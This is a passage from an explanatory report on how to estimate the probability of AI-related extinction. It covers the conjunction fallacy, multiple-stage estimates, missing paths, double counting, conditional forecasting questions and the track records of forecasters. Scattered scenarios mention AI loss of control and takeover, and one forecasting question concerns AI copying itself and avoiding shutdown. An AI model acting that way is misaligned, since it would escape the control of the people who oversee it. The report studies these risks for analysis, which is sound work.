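The forecasters made the same error about oil. They put the chance of a 30% fall in American consumption at 0.22%, but the chance of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices at 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman, who published the results in 1983, called this the conjunction fallacy. They suggested that a plausible cause makes an outcome easier to believe, and that when people estimate the chance of both, their answers move towards the chance of the outcome *given* the cause.

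A vivid story that runs from an AI-enabled attack through war to extinction could seem more likely than it is. Multiplying estimates for each stage gives some protection, because the product can't be higher than the probability of the first stage. But the story might still raise the estimates for individual stages.

The second experiment shows how people can underestimate whatever is missing from a list. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be the cause. People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". They attributed 39% in total to the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. A second group saw a version without those three branches, so they should have attributed about 47% to "all other problems", but they attributed only 14%.

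Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested three explanations: people don't think of the missing causes, they are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they trust the diagram to be complete. They found that failing to think of missing causes is a broad threat to estimates of this kind, and that uncertainty about the branches sometimes adds to the problem.

Someone who considers a single path to extinction may likewise assign too little probability to all the others, which makes the total too low. The Istanbul forecasters' error would make that same path look too likely, and both errors can affect one estimate. Neither experiment shows which error would be larger, and participants in neither one estimated a series of conditional probabilities. In the car experiment, participants were told that the car had failed and only had to divide the probability among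 possible causes, whereas an analyst of extinction risk also has to judge how likely extinction is.

### When a long list makes the total too high

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a cause more importance when they saw it as two separate branches. This can lead to the opposite of the multiple-stage fallacy, where an analyst lists many separate ways for a disaster to happen, gives each a modest probability, and overestimates the total. Suppose there are ten independent ways, each with a true chance of 0.5%, but the analyst gives each 5% because that sounds cautious. The true chance of at least one happening is about 5%, but the analyst's estimates imply about 40%.

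People seldom write out a calculation like this. More often, they say that there are many routes to disaster and let the reader conclude that one will probably happen. That argument needs numbers as much as a chain of stages does.

Even numbers that sound optimistic can produce this error. Harms imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next 100 years, because 99% seems reasonable for a distant year such as 2093. Multiplying those chances together gives a 63% chance that AI kills everyone within the century. The person would need a reason to think the danger in 2093 is still 1% after humanity has already lived with such AI for decades.

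### How to check an estimate

A direct estimate of the total is most useful when the analyst makes it before working out the stages, or gets it from somebody who hasn't seen them. The question should give only the end point and the deadline, because a detailed story could raise the answer, as it did in Istanbul. If the direct estimate differs from the product of the stage probabilities, the analyst can work out which stage would have to change to make them match. The superforecasters' chance of disempowerment would have to be 24% instead of 5% for their product to reach their direct answer of 1%, with their other answers unchanged. They could then ask whether 24% or a total of 0.2% is easier to defend. The direct estimate may be wrong, as Silver's later view of Trump was.

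Merging stages and estimating the total again shows whether the number of stages affects the result. Soares did this with his own estimates and got 77% with three stages and 69% with six, a drop consistent with the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith got 4.6% with three stages and 5.1% with six, but he had tried to make his versions agree.

Splitting a stage can help when its probability looks surprisingly low. Someone who gives disempowerment a 5% chance could separately estimate the chance that AI takes control of one large country and the chance that it then takes control of the rest of the world. If those estimates are 30% and 40%, their product is 12% rather than 5%, so at least one of the three estimates has to change.

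Before estimating a later stage, the analyst can also write a short history of how the earlier ones happened. If the later stage is a nuclear exchange following an AI-enabled attack and a great power war, the history would have to explain why investigators did not identify the attacker in time and why leaders failed to calm the crisis. The analyst can then ask whether the same causes would persist once the war had begun. Writing more than one history is useful because the war might begin between two cautious governments that did not want it, or between two that did. If both histories are equally likely, and the chance of a nuclear exchange is 10% in the first and 40% in the second, the estimate for the stage is 25%.

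## Checking for missing paths, feedback and double counting

Even an unbiased analyst could get the wrong total, because a list of stages may misdescribe how catastrophes happen. It can omit some routes to extinction, include the same route twice, or leave out how one disaster changes the chance of the next.

### Adding a second path

In the report's first invented example, an AI-enabled attack leads to a great power war, then a nuclear exchange, then extinction. The war could also lead a government to deploy an AI system that it then fails to control. Suppose this has a 10% chance of happening, given the attack and the war, and a 30% chance of ending in extinction if it does.

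| Path | Calculation | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, war, nuclear exchange, extinction | 10% × 5% × 20% × 2% | 0.002% |
| Attack, war, loss of control, extinction | 10% × 5% × 10% × 30% | 0.015% |
| Sum | | 0.017% |

The sum is 8.5 times the original total, so months of work on the chance of a nuclear exchange would have improved the estimate for only about an eighth of the risk.

Adding the two products is right only if no future counts towards both. But some wars could bring both a nuclear exchange and a loss of control. The 2% in the first row is also the chance of extinction from any cause after the exchange, so it may already include AI systems that desperate governments deploy later. To avoid the overlap, the analyst can sort wars into outcomes that exclude one another, as in this new set of invented numbers:

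| Outcome of the war | Chance, given the war | Extinction, given the outcome | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| Nuclear exchange only | 17% | 2% | 0.34% |
| Loss of control only | 7% | 30% | 2.1% |
| Both | 3% | 40% | 1.2% |

The products add up to 3.64%. Multiplying this by the 0.5% chance of the attack and the war gives 0.018%. This is slightly more than the simple sum because survivors of a nuclear war would find it harder to resist an AI. But if the bombs destroyed the data centres the AI needed, the chance in the last row might be 10% rather than 40%. The total would then be 0.014%, and the simple sum would be too high.

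Sienicki and Sienicki point out that blocking an essential step in one path reduces the risk from that path only, so analysts should check for other paths and shared weaknesses before judging the overall risk. A treaty that prevented every nuclear exchange would remove 0.002 of the 0.017 percentage points in the first table. It might remove less if a losing government that could not use nuclear weapons turned to untested AI instead.

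### Harms that accumulate

Some routes to catastrophe have no obvious first event. Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two hypotheses in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. On the "decisive" hypothesis, an existential catastrophe comes from one abrupt, large event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller AI-related harms weaken society over time, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

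Kasirzadeh illustrates the second with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made reasoned public debate almost impossible, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Unstable markets crash and riots break out. People who have stopped trusting what they see and hear resist efforts to restore order, while AI failures spread to hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with problems at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

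Much of the danger comes from what happened before the cyberattack, although an analyst could write the events after it as a chain. The scenario combines five kinds of harm: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance that destroys trust, economic disruption and loss of rights. Suppose a blackout has a 0.1% chance of causing permanent collapse in a healthy society, and each kind of harm triples that chance.

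| Kinds of harm already present | Chance that a blackout causes permanent collapse |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 8.1% |
| 5 | 24.3% |

Someone who studied each harm separately would find that it adds only 0.2 percentage points. Adding five such increases to the original 0.1% gives 1.1%, less than a twentieth of the true figure. An estimate from a chain that starts with only one of the harms would be too low for the same reason.

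The analyst could begin the event tree with the state of society, as with the fragile and robust worlds in an earlier section, if that state stayed fixed. But in Kasirzadeh's account it keeps changing. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with still more surveillance. Stages that run in one direction can't represent this loop, so the analyst needs a model that updates the state of society after each event.

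A simple formula shows when feedback matters. Suppose each disaster sets off *r* further disasters on average, by leaving people poorer, angrier or worse governed. If *r* is below 1, the expected number of disasters, including the first, is:

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *r*)

With *r* at 0.5, the expected total is 2 disasters. A chain that stops after the first round of further disasters gives 1.5, which is fairly close. With *r* at 0.9, the expected total is 10, but the chain gives only 1.9. With *r* at 1 or above, the expected total grows without limit unless something changes *r*.

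Nobody knows what *r* is, or whether the harms in the table triple the danger. If each raised it by only a tenth, all five would raise the chance of collapse from 0.1% to 0.16%, and an analyst could safely ignore them. Kasirzadeh gives no probabilities and leaves the critical thresholds to later research. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that the hypothesis is too complex to be useful for prediction, and replies that the world really is that complex, so people should monitor for signs of approaching collapse. This is a good reason to collect data, but analysts still have no estimate to use in the meantime.

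Another objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh answers that today's world is far more connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. That explains how a collapse could become global, but not why the survivors could never rebuild, so an analyst would still have to estimate the chance of that separately.

### When one catastrophe exposes people to another

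Lawrence, Shipman and colleagues describe a wider class of such problems in *Global systemic risk*. Threats that researchers usually study separately can interact, a local shock can cascade, and slow stresses can wear down the world's ability to withstand a catastrophe. A local shock cascaded in March 2021, when a single container ship, the Ever Given, blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade.

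Connections between countries can also reduce risk, because a country with a bad harvest can buy food from another. The researchers Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam compare this to tying together 100 ladders that lean against a wall. Each ladder becomes less likely to fall, but if one does, they all do. Suppose each loose ladder has a 1% chance of falling in a storm, and the tied ladders have a 0.1% chance of falling together. Tying them cuts the average number of fallen ladders from one to 0.1. It also raises the chance of all 100 falling from almost nothing to 0.1%, and only this change matters for an estimate of extinction.

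*Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) describes how one disaster could cause another. In its scenario, people cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere but continue to emit greenhouse gases. The particles fall out within about five years, so people have to keep replacing them. If a pandemic or nuclear war stopped them, temperatures could rise by about 2°C per decade, ten times the 2013 rate. Surviving farmers might not know which crops to plant, or might not have the right seeds. Baum and his coauthors could not rule out extinction. Carnegie Endowment (2025) also lists this rapid warming, called "termination shock", among the global catastrophic risks of geoengineering.

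The first disaster would have to be enormous to stop the spraying. If many countries could do it, even a disaster on the scale of World War II would not be enough, because that war left major industrial countries able to carry on. Two catastrophes can also partly offset each other. Soot from a nuclear war would cool the Earth while the sprayed particles were disappearing, although temperatures might rise steeply once both were gone.

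Baum and colleagues ask whether the spraying would raise or lower the chance that advanced civilization is permanently destroyed. In simplified form, they compare two quantities:

Risk removed = P(no other catastrophe) × P(destruction by climate change alone)

Risk added = P(other catastrophe) × [P(destruction with spraying) − P(destruction without spraying)]

Suppose there is a 10% chance of another catastrophe, and climate change alone has a 0.1% chance of destroying civilization. Spraying removes 90% × 0.1%, or 0.09 percentage points of risk. If spraying raises the chance that the other catastrophe is permanent from 2% to 3%, it adds 10% × 1%, or 0.1 points, so it is slightly harmful overall. If it raises that chance only to 2.5%, it adds 0.05 points, so it is worthwhile.

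Dependence on AI could create a similar hidden danger. A country might safely let AI run its power grid and food deliveries for decades, and forget how to manage without it. A war that destroyed the data centres would then also stop food deliveries. An analyst who estimated the chance of surviving such a war from studies of today's economy would miss this danger.

### Counting the same danger twice

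The more paths analysts add, the more likely they are to overestimate the risk by double counting shared drivers, an error Kempkey and colleagues warn about.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that dangerous AI tools spread widely, and that if they do, terrorism, war and loss of control each independently have a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 10% × (1 − 50% × 50% × 50%), or 8.75%. Adding the overall probabilities of the three paths, 5% each, would give 15%, which is impossible because the tools spread only 10% of the time.

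If the probability of each single stage or path stays the same, a common cause therefore raises the chance that every stage of one path happens but lowers the chance that at least one of several paths happens. This reduction is tiny when the paths are unlikely. If each path in the example had a 1% chance of leading to extinction instead of a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe, the sum would be 0.3% and the correct answer 0.297%.

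Analysts can make a larger error by combining two models of the same events. In the earlier example of Model B, smaller wars raised the risk of a great power war from 4% to 6% a decade. Suppose Model A gives a 1% chance that a smaller war itself grows into a great power war. If the increase in Model B already includes such wars, adding the 1% counts them twice and gives 7% instead of 6%.

Cases that fit two categories need a rule so that they are counted only once. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* counts every mixed case under loss of control. For instance, if an uncontrolled AI corrupted public information so badly that a nuclear war followed, the case would count under loss of control and not under nuclear war.

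The rule keeps the total correct, but it affects the comparison between categories. The team's figures were 5.7% for loss of control and 6.0% for other causes. If mixed cases make up one percentage point of the 5.7%, moving them to other causes would give 4.7% and 7.0%. The team wanted funders to give more attention to the other causes, so its rule worked against its conclusion. Someone who added a separate estimate for nuclear war to the team's total would count the mixed cases twice.

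### Whether disasters make people safer

A disaster can also lower later risk if it frightens governments into acting. The first section's formula for a disaster's contribution can show this, but a model that only adds up paths to extinction can't, because no path has a negative probability. In that section's example, the chance of extinction was 1.0% without an AI-enabled attack and 1.2% with one. If the attack led to safeguards that cut the 1.2% to 0.9%, its contribution would be 10% × (0.9% − 1.0%), or −0.01 percentage points.

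Governments have responded in this way before. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and agreed to limit nuclear tests. Within five months of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, countries had negotiated two conventions on nuclear emergencies. Scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and governments agreed two years later to restrict the chemicals responsible.

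But people remember these cases partly because agreements followed. The 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, but governments produced only a non-binding plan afterwards. COVID-19 caused between 15 million and 35 million extra deaths, yet countries have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic, according to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong.

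In a larger sample, countries that had more or worse disasters also did not generally improve their disaster policies more than other countries did. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 10,976 natural hazard events with disaster policies in 85 countries over eight years. Nohrstedt adds, in Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (2021), that neither a country's level of development nor the type of disaster made a difference.

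This is evidence against assuming that disasters normally lead to a protective response. It is weaker evidence about an AI disaster that kills millions, because most of the events Nohrstedt and colleagues studied were far smaller, and because governments can restrict AI developers but cannot prevent earthquakes.

The successful cases had advantages that an AI disaster might lack. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded, the International Atomic Energy Agency already had members from both sides of the Cold War and staff who could draft treaties. Radiation detectors in Sweden left little doubt that something had gone wrong. When scientists found the ozone hole, the chemical company DuPont had already developed profitable substitutes for the chemicals that caused it.

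*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists the conditions a disaster would have to meet to prompt effective action on AI. These include coming early enough, shocking people, being obviously linked to AI, and turning people against further AI development. An AI-designed pandemic would be shocking, but investigators might never prove that AI was involved, and governments might speed up medical AI in response. After a cyberattack, governments might buy more AI for defence. If a rival state had carried out the attack, people would probably be angry at that state rather than at AI.

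Blaming a rival for an AI-enabled attack can lead to war and also makes joint safeguards less likely. An analyst could therefore estimate the response separately for attacks that governments blame on a rival and for those they blame on a criminal group or a malfunction, instead of guessing an average.

*Warning shots*, another post, argues that past disasters are a poor guide here because in most of those cases politicians could wait for a disaster before acting, whereas the first major AI disaster could kill everyone. Politicians who understand this may act after a minor incident or an expert warning. If so, their response lowers the chance of the first stage, and the analyst shouldn't also use it to lower the chance of later stages without a separate reason.

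### The chance of a second shock

The arguments about weakened societies and stronger safeguards meet in one calculation. Suppose a disaster leaves the world vulnerable for some years. The formula used earlier for nuclear war also gives the chance that at least one further shock arrives before the world recovers:

P(second shock) = 1 − e^(−rate × years)

In this invented example, recovery takes 20 years.

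| Effect of the first disaster on the rate | Rate per year | Chance of a second shock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 18% |
| Triples, because governments are weak and hostile to one another | 3% | 45% |
| Halves, because governments restrict dangerous technology | 0.5% | 10% |

Under the same formula, a disaster can therefore raise or lower the risk. If tripling and halving are equally likely, the average chance is 27%, compared with the original 18%. The average stays above 18% as long as the probability of tripling is more than about one in four.

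The two effects could also occur one after the other. Governments might be in chaos for five years, with the rate at 3%, and then enforce strict safeguards for 15 years, with the rate at 0.5%. The expected number of shocks is 5 × 3% + 15 × 0.5%, or 22.5%, which gives a 20% chance of at least one. That is slightly worse than no change, even though the safeguards last three times as long as the chaos. Slow recovery can also cancel the benefit of safeguards. If they halve the original rate but recovery takes 40 years, the chance of a second shock is back to 18%.

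The analyst also has to estimate how deadly the second shock would be. Suppose it would have a 1% chance of causing extinction in a healthy world and a 5% chance in a damaged one. Without the first disaster, the risk over 20 years is 18% × 1%, or 0.18%. If the disaster happens and new safeguards halve the rate of second shocks, the risk is about 0.48%. The safeguards would have to cut the rate by more than four-fifths to make up for the greater vulnerability. A minor incident that frightened people without doing much damage would be far more likely to reduce the risk overall.

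### Which way a model is likely to be wrong

Whether an estimate is likely to be too high or too low depends on how the analyst built the model and what the result is supposed to measure. If someone presents a single chain as the whole risk of extinction from AI, every missing path makes the total too low. Missing feedback usually does too, if disasters tend to provoke further disasters. The same chain may still be an accurate estimate of the risk from its own path.

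A long list of paths is more likely to give a total that is too high, particularly when the paths have large probabilities or come from different authors. Overlap makes little difference when each path has a probability of a fraction of a percent, and one missing path could then change the total more than all the double counting. An estimate of what an attack *adds* to the risk can also be too high if the analyst ignores the safeguards the attack might prompt.

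Other models divide up a total, as the 2023 team did when it split a forecast for all AI catastrophes into categories. In such a model, overlooking a path does not change the overall probability of catastrophe, but it makes the listed categories look more likely than they are. It can also change the estimate of existential risk if people would be more or less likely to recover from the overlooked catastrophes than from the listed ones. Finding more paths will not correct an error in the original forecast.

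## Testing the estimates and reporting the result

### Which stages events can test

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction after it comes true, and each year of survival is consistent with both a low risk and a fairly high one. Some earlier stages involve more common events, so analysts can compare their estimates for those stages with what happens.

Estimates about minor AI-enabled attacks are the easiest to test. After each attack, analysts can record how long investigators took to identify the attacker, whether ministers accused a foreign state before then, and whether the accusation was right. Crises between nuclear-armed states are rarer, and a five-year test might include only one or two. Nuclear use is rarer still, and five years without it would barely favour an estimate of 0.1% a year over one of 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute will check the 2022 tournament's forecasts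 of nuclear use in 2030, but for the same reason we will learn little about who was right if no nuclear weapon is used.

Success at forecasting common events is only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting rare ones. A forecaster could learn to predict how ministers respond to a blackout in one town and still be wrong about a national blackout during a standoff over Taiwan.

When no event will settle a question in time, organizers can reward top forecasters for accurately predicting one another's judgments. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes this method and calls it reciprocal scoring. It gives forecasters a reason to take the question seriously, but they can still score well if they all make the same mistake.

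### Writing a conditional question

An analyst who wants evidence on how often AI-enabled attacks lead to disputes between states could ask, "If an AI-enabled cyberattack cuts power to at least 100,000 people for 24 hours before 2029, will the victim's government publicly blame another state within 90 days?" The analyst would also need a rule for deciding whether the attackers used AI, such as requiring a finding by the country's cybersecurity agency within a year.

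If no such blackout happens, the organizer cancels the question without scoring anyone. The analyst learns something about how rare these attacks are, but nothing about how governments assign blame. With 20 such questions, each with an independent 10% chance that its condition occurs, only two would be scored on average, and there is a 12% chance that none would be. Forecasters also have little reason to spend time on a question they expect to be canceled.

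Lowering the threshold to 10,000 people would make cancellation less likely, but the question would be about a less serious event. The analyst could instead ask whether both the attack and the accusation will happen, which always has an answer. But a forecast of 3% could mean a 10% chance of the attack and a 30% chance of an accusation after it, or 3% and 100%. Asking for the two probabilities separately is better, because the forecast for the attack gets a score whether or not the attack happens.

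### What sceptics and worried experts disagreed about

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues used conditional questions to study why people disagree about AI. In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. For eight weeks, the participants debated on a forum and held video calls in which they had to summarize each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

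The sceptics and the concerned group estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public were responding to AI.

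Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Both groups also put the chance of AI outperforming humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 at about 90%. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The two groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, of a wider set of bad outcomes within the next 1,000 years, including large falls in population or well-being, so some of their disagreement about 2100 is about timing.

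They also disagreed about staged arguments. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. One concerned participant thought instead that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The participants did not settle this dispute, which Soares and Carlsmith had also had, in eight weeks of discussion.

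The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that a question that could remove most of a large disagreement probably doesn't exist, because if it did, people would already disagree less.

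Another question was whether at least two of the United States, China, the European Union and Russia would officially declare war on each other by 2030 and remain at war for at least a year. This question bears directly on the path from war to loss of control.

| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the war | 11.5% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, given the war | 40% | 0.20% |
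| AI catastrophe by 2100, given no war | 19% | 0.12% |

By the first section's formula for a contribution, war adds about 2.4 percentage points (11.5% × 21%) to the concerned group's risk and only 0.0016 points to the sceptics'. Both groups thought that war would make an AI catastrophe more likely.

These figures are rough, because participants spent no more than ten minutes on the question and the medians in a column may come from different people. The wording is also a problem, because states seldom declare war officially and a nuclear war that ended within weeks would not count.

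Rosenberg and colleagues also note that people can read a conditional question as being about what they would believe after learning that the war had happened, or about how much the war itself would change the risk. Most participants seem to have answered the first question. Those answers are the right ones for multiplying probabilities along a path, but they can exaggerate the benefit of preventing war.

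### Finding questions that would change the estimate

To choose which questions are worth asking, analysts can calculate how much uncertainty each answer would remove on average. For a probability *p*, a standard measure of uncertainty is:

H(*p*) = −*p* × log *p* − (1 − *p*) × log(1 − *p*)

In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice gives existential catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and that catastrophe would then have a 28% chance. Her answers imply a 15.7% chance if AI does not show this. The share of her uncertainty that the answer would remove is:

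1 − [35% × H(28%) + 65% × H(15.7%)] ÷ H(20%) = about 2%

An event that would change her mind completely could score lower than this if she thought it almost impossible.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used this measure to test a way of finding better questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Most interviewees described a path of increasingly strong warning signs of extinction through AI, choosing events with at least a 10% chance given the earlier ones. The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions, had eight sceptical superforecasters spend about a minute on each, and then chose a smaller set for longer surveys. Anyone whose survey answers contradicted each other was asked to revise them. For example, if someone gives an event a 20% chance, and extinction a 10% chance if that event happens,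 that path alone has a 2% chance, so they can't give extinction a 1% chance overall.

The questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. These were the superforecasters' average answers for four of the events:

| Event | Chance of the event | Extinction risk after the event, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and experts judge the response ineffective | 6% | 23 times |
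| AI systems block many people's access to money, voting, travel or other essentials by 2030 | 16% | 13 times |
| Experts say by 2030 that pathogens able to cause extinction will soon be cheap and practical to make | 39% | 1.9 times |
| Governments publicly give AI a role in nuclear weapons decisions by 2030, or nuclear experts worry about AI | 18% | 1.5 times |

The average depends heavily on one person, so the first row may offer weaker support than it seems to for the idea that a smaller AI disaster could raise the risk of extinction. In the second row, one superforecaster would have raised the risk from 0.1% to 10%, while the other seven would not have changed it on average.

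A conditional tree shows how several events together change the estimated risk. Seven superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of four events, including the first and third in the table. If both of those happened, their average estimate of the risk would rise from 0.94% to 6.2%, a factor of 6.6. Multiplying the table's separate figures for the two events would have given a factor of 44. The single extreme answer explains some of the difference, but two events can also provide some of the same warning, so analysts need to ask about combinations directly.

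The method takes a lot of work, and it measures only what forecasters expect would change their minds. Nobody will know whether the forecasters predicted their own reactions correctly until the events happen or the deadlines pass.

### How forecasters have done so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. But on four tests of AI progress, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from superforecasters. Superforecasters had also given a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so.

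Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and faster growth in carbon capture than occurred. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, people who did well on these questions were no more or less worried about extinction than the others, so the results don't show whose long-term estimates to trust.

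In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median prediction for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI agents, to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

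Forecasters have predicted some aspects of AI progress better than others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was almost exactly right. The forecast was 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skill that is more relevant to the chance of an AI-enabled attack. According to Todd, most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. Rapid progress on tests therefore doesn't guarantee equally rapid effects on the world.

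An analyst who has underestimated AI progress should probably expect dangerous attacks sooner. Suppose attackers get the necessary AI in 2029 instead of 2032, and the chance of a major attack is 2% a year from then on. The chance of an attack by the end of 2036 rises from 9.6% to 14.9%. If the probabilities for the later stages stay the same, the overall estimate of extinction risk also rises by about half.

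The forecasting record does not show that people also underestimate war or extinction. Someone can misjudge how quickly AI will learn mathematics and still be right about how cautious presidents are. Faster AI progress could leave governments less time to prepare, but an analyst who raises the estimates for the later stages for this reason has to argue for the increase separately.

### Sensitivity analysis

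Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs to an estimate to see how much the result changes. The table shows this for the report's first invented example, changing one stage at a time. The ranges are also invented, though the last is about as wide as the spread of figures implied by the 2022 tournament's nuclear forecasts.

| Stage | Central figure | Range | Total across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
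| Major AI-enabled attack | 10% | 5–20% | 0.001–0.004% |
| Great power war, given the attack | 5% | 2.5–10% | 0.001–0.004% |
| Nuclear exchange, given the war | 20% | 10–40% | 0.001–0.004% |
| Extinction, given the exchange | 2% | 0.2–20% | 0.0002–0.02% |

The last stage causes most of the uncertainty, so it would be the most useful one to study if research could narrow its range. It may not be the best stage to intervene in, however. Halving the probability of any one stage halves the total for the path, so the product of the stage probabilities isn't enough to decide where to spend money.

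The choice depends partly on which stages appear in more than one path. In the previous section, a second path led from the same attack and war to loss of control, and the two paths' probabilities added up to 0.017%. Halving the chance of war after an attack would remove 0.0085 percentage points, while halving the chance of a nuclear exchange would remove 0.001. But if halving the chance of war cost 20 times as much, halving the chance of an exchange would reduce the risk more per dollar. Feasibility also matters, since governments may know how to store more food but not how to make a frightened rival trust them. Food stores would also help after an asteroid impact, a benefit that this estimate leaves out.

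Analysts should test which paths they include as well as the numbers, because adding the second path changed the total far more than doubling the estimate for any one stage would.

### A reporting standard

Readers can check an estimate, or replace its numbers with their own, only if the analyst publishes all its parts. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* recommends trying out another person's stages with one's own probabilities. For the four-stage example, a full report could look like this:

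| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| End point | Death of all humans following a nuclear exchange |
| Time span | Attack by the end of 2036, war within two years of the attack, exchange within five years of the war's start, extinction within 50 years of the exchange; 2093 at the latest |
| Stages | 10%, 5%, 20% and 2%, each given all the earlier stages |
| Ranges | As in the table above, with a 90% chance that each range contains the right figure |
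| Total | Median 0.002%, mean about 0.007%, 90% range 0.00015–0.027% |
| Assumed links | Errors in the four figures are independent; if they all go the same way, the range is 0.000025–0.16% |
| Omitted paths | Loss of control during the war, pandemics after it, wars without an AI-enabled attack |
| Direct estimate | 0.05% for extinction by 2093 through nuclear war from any cause, by a colleague who had not seen the stages |

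The estimates for the first three stages could each be wrong by a factor of 2, and the estimate for the last by a factor of 10. If the uncertainty about each stage follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the total could be wrong by a factor of about 13. We get this factor by adding the squares of the four factors' logarithms, taking the square root and converting back. The central figures are medians, so under the same assumption the mean total is higher.

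The direct estimate is higher than the path's total, as it should be, because it covers nuclear wars from any cause. The mean of 0.007% implies that about a seventh of the risk of extinction through nuclear war comes from wars that follow an AI-enabled attack. An analyst who finds that share implausible has to revise at least one of the two estimates.

The report should also say that the total is the chance of the whole path, not the smaller amount the attack adds to the risk.

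Deadlines let the analyst update the estimate as events unfold. If a major attack happens in 2029, the first stage becomes certain and the median total rises tenfold, to 0.02%. If no great power war follows within two years, that attack no longer adds to the probability of extinction by this path.
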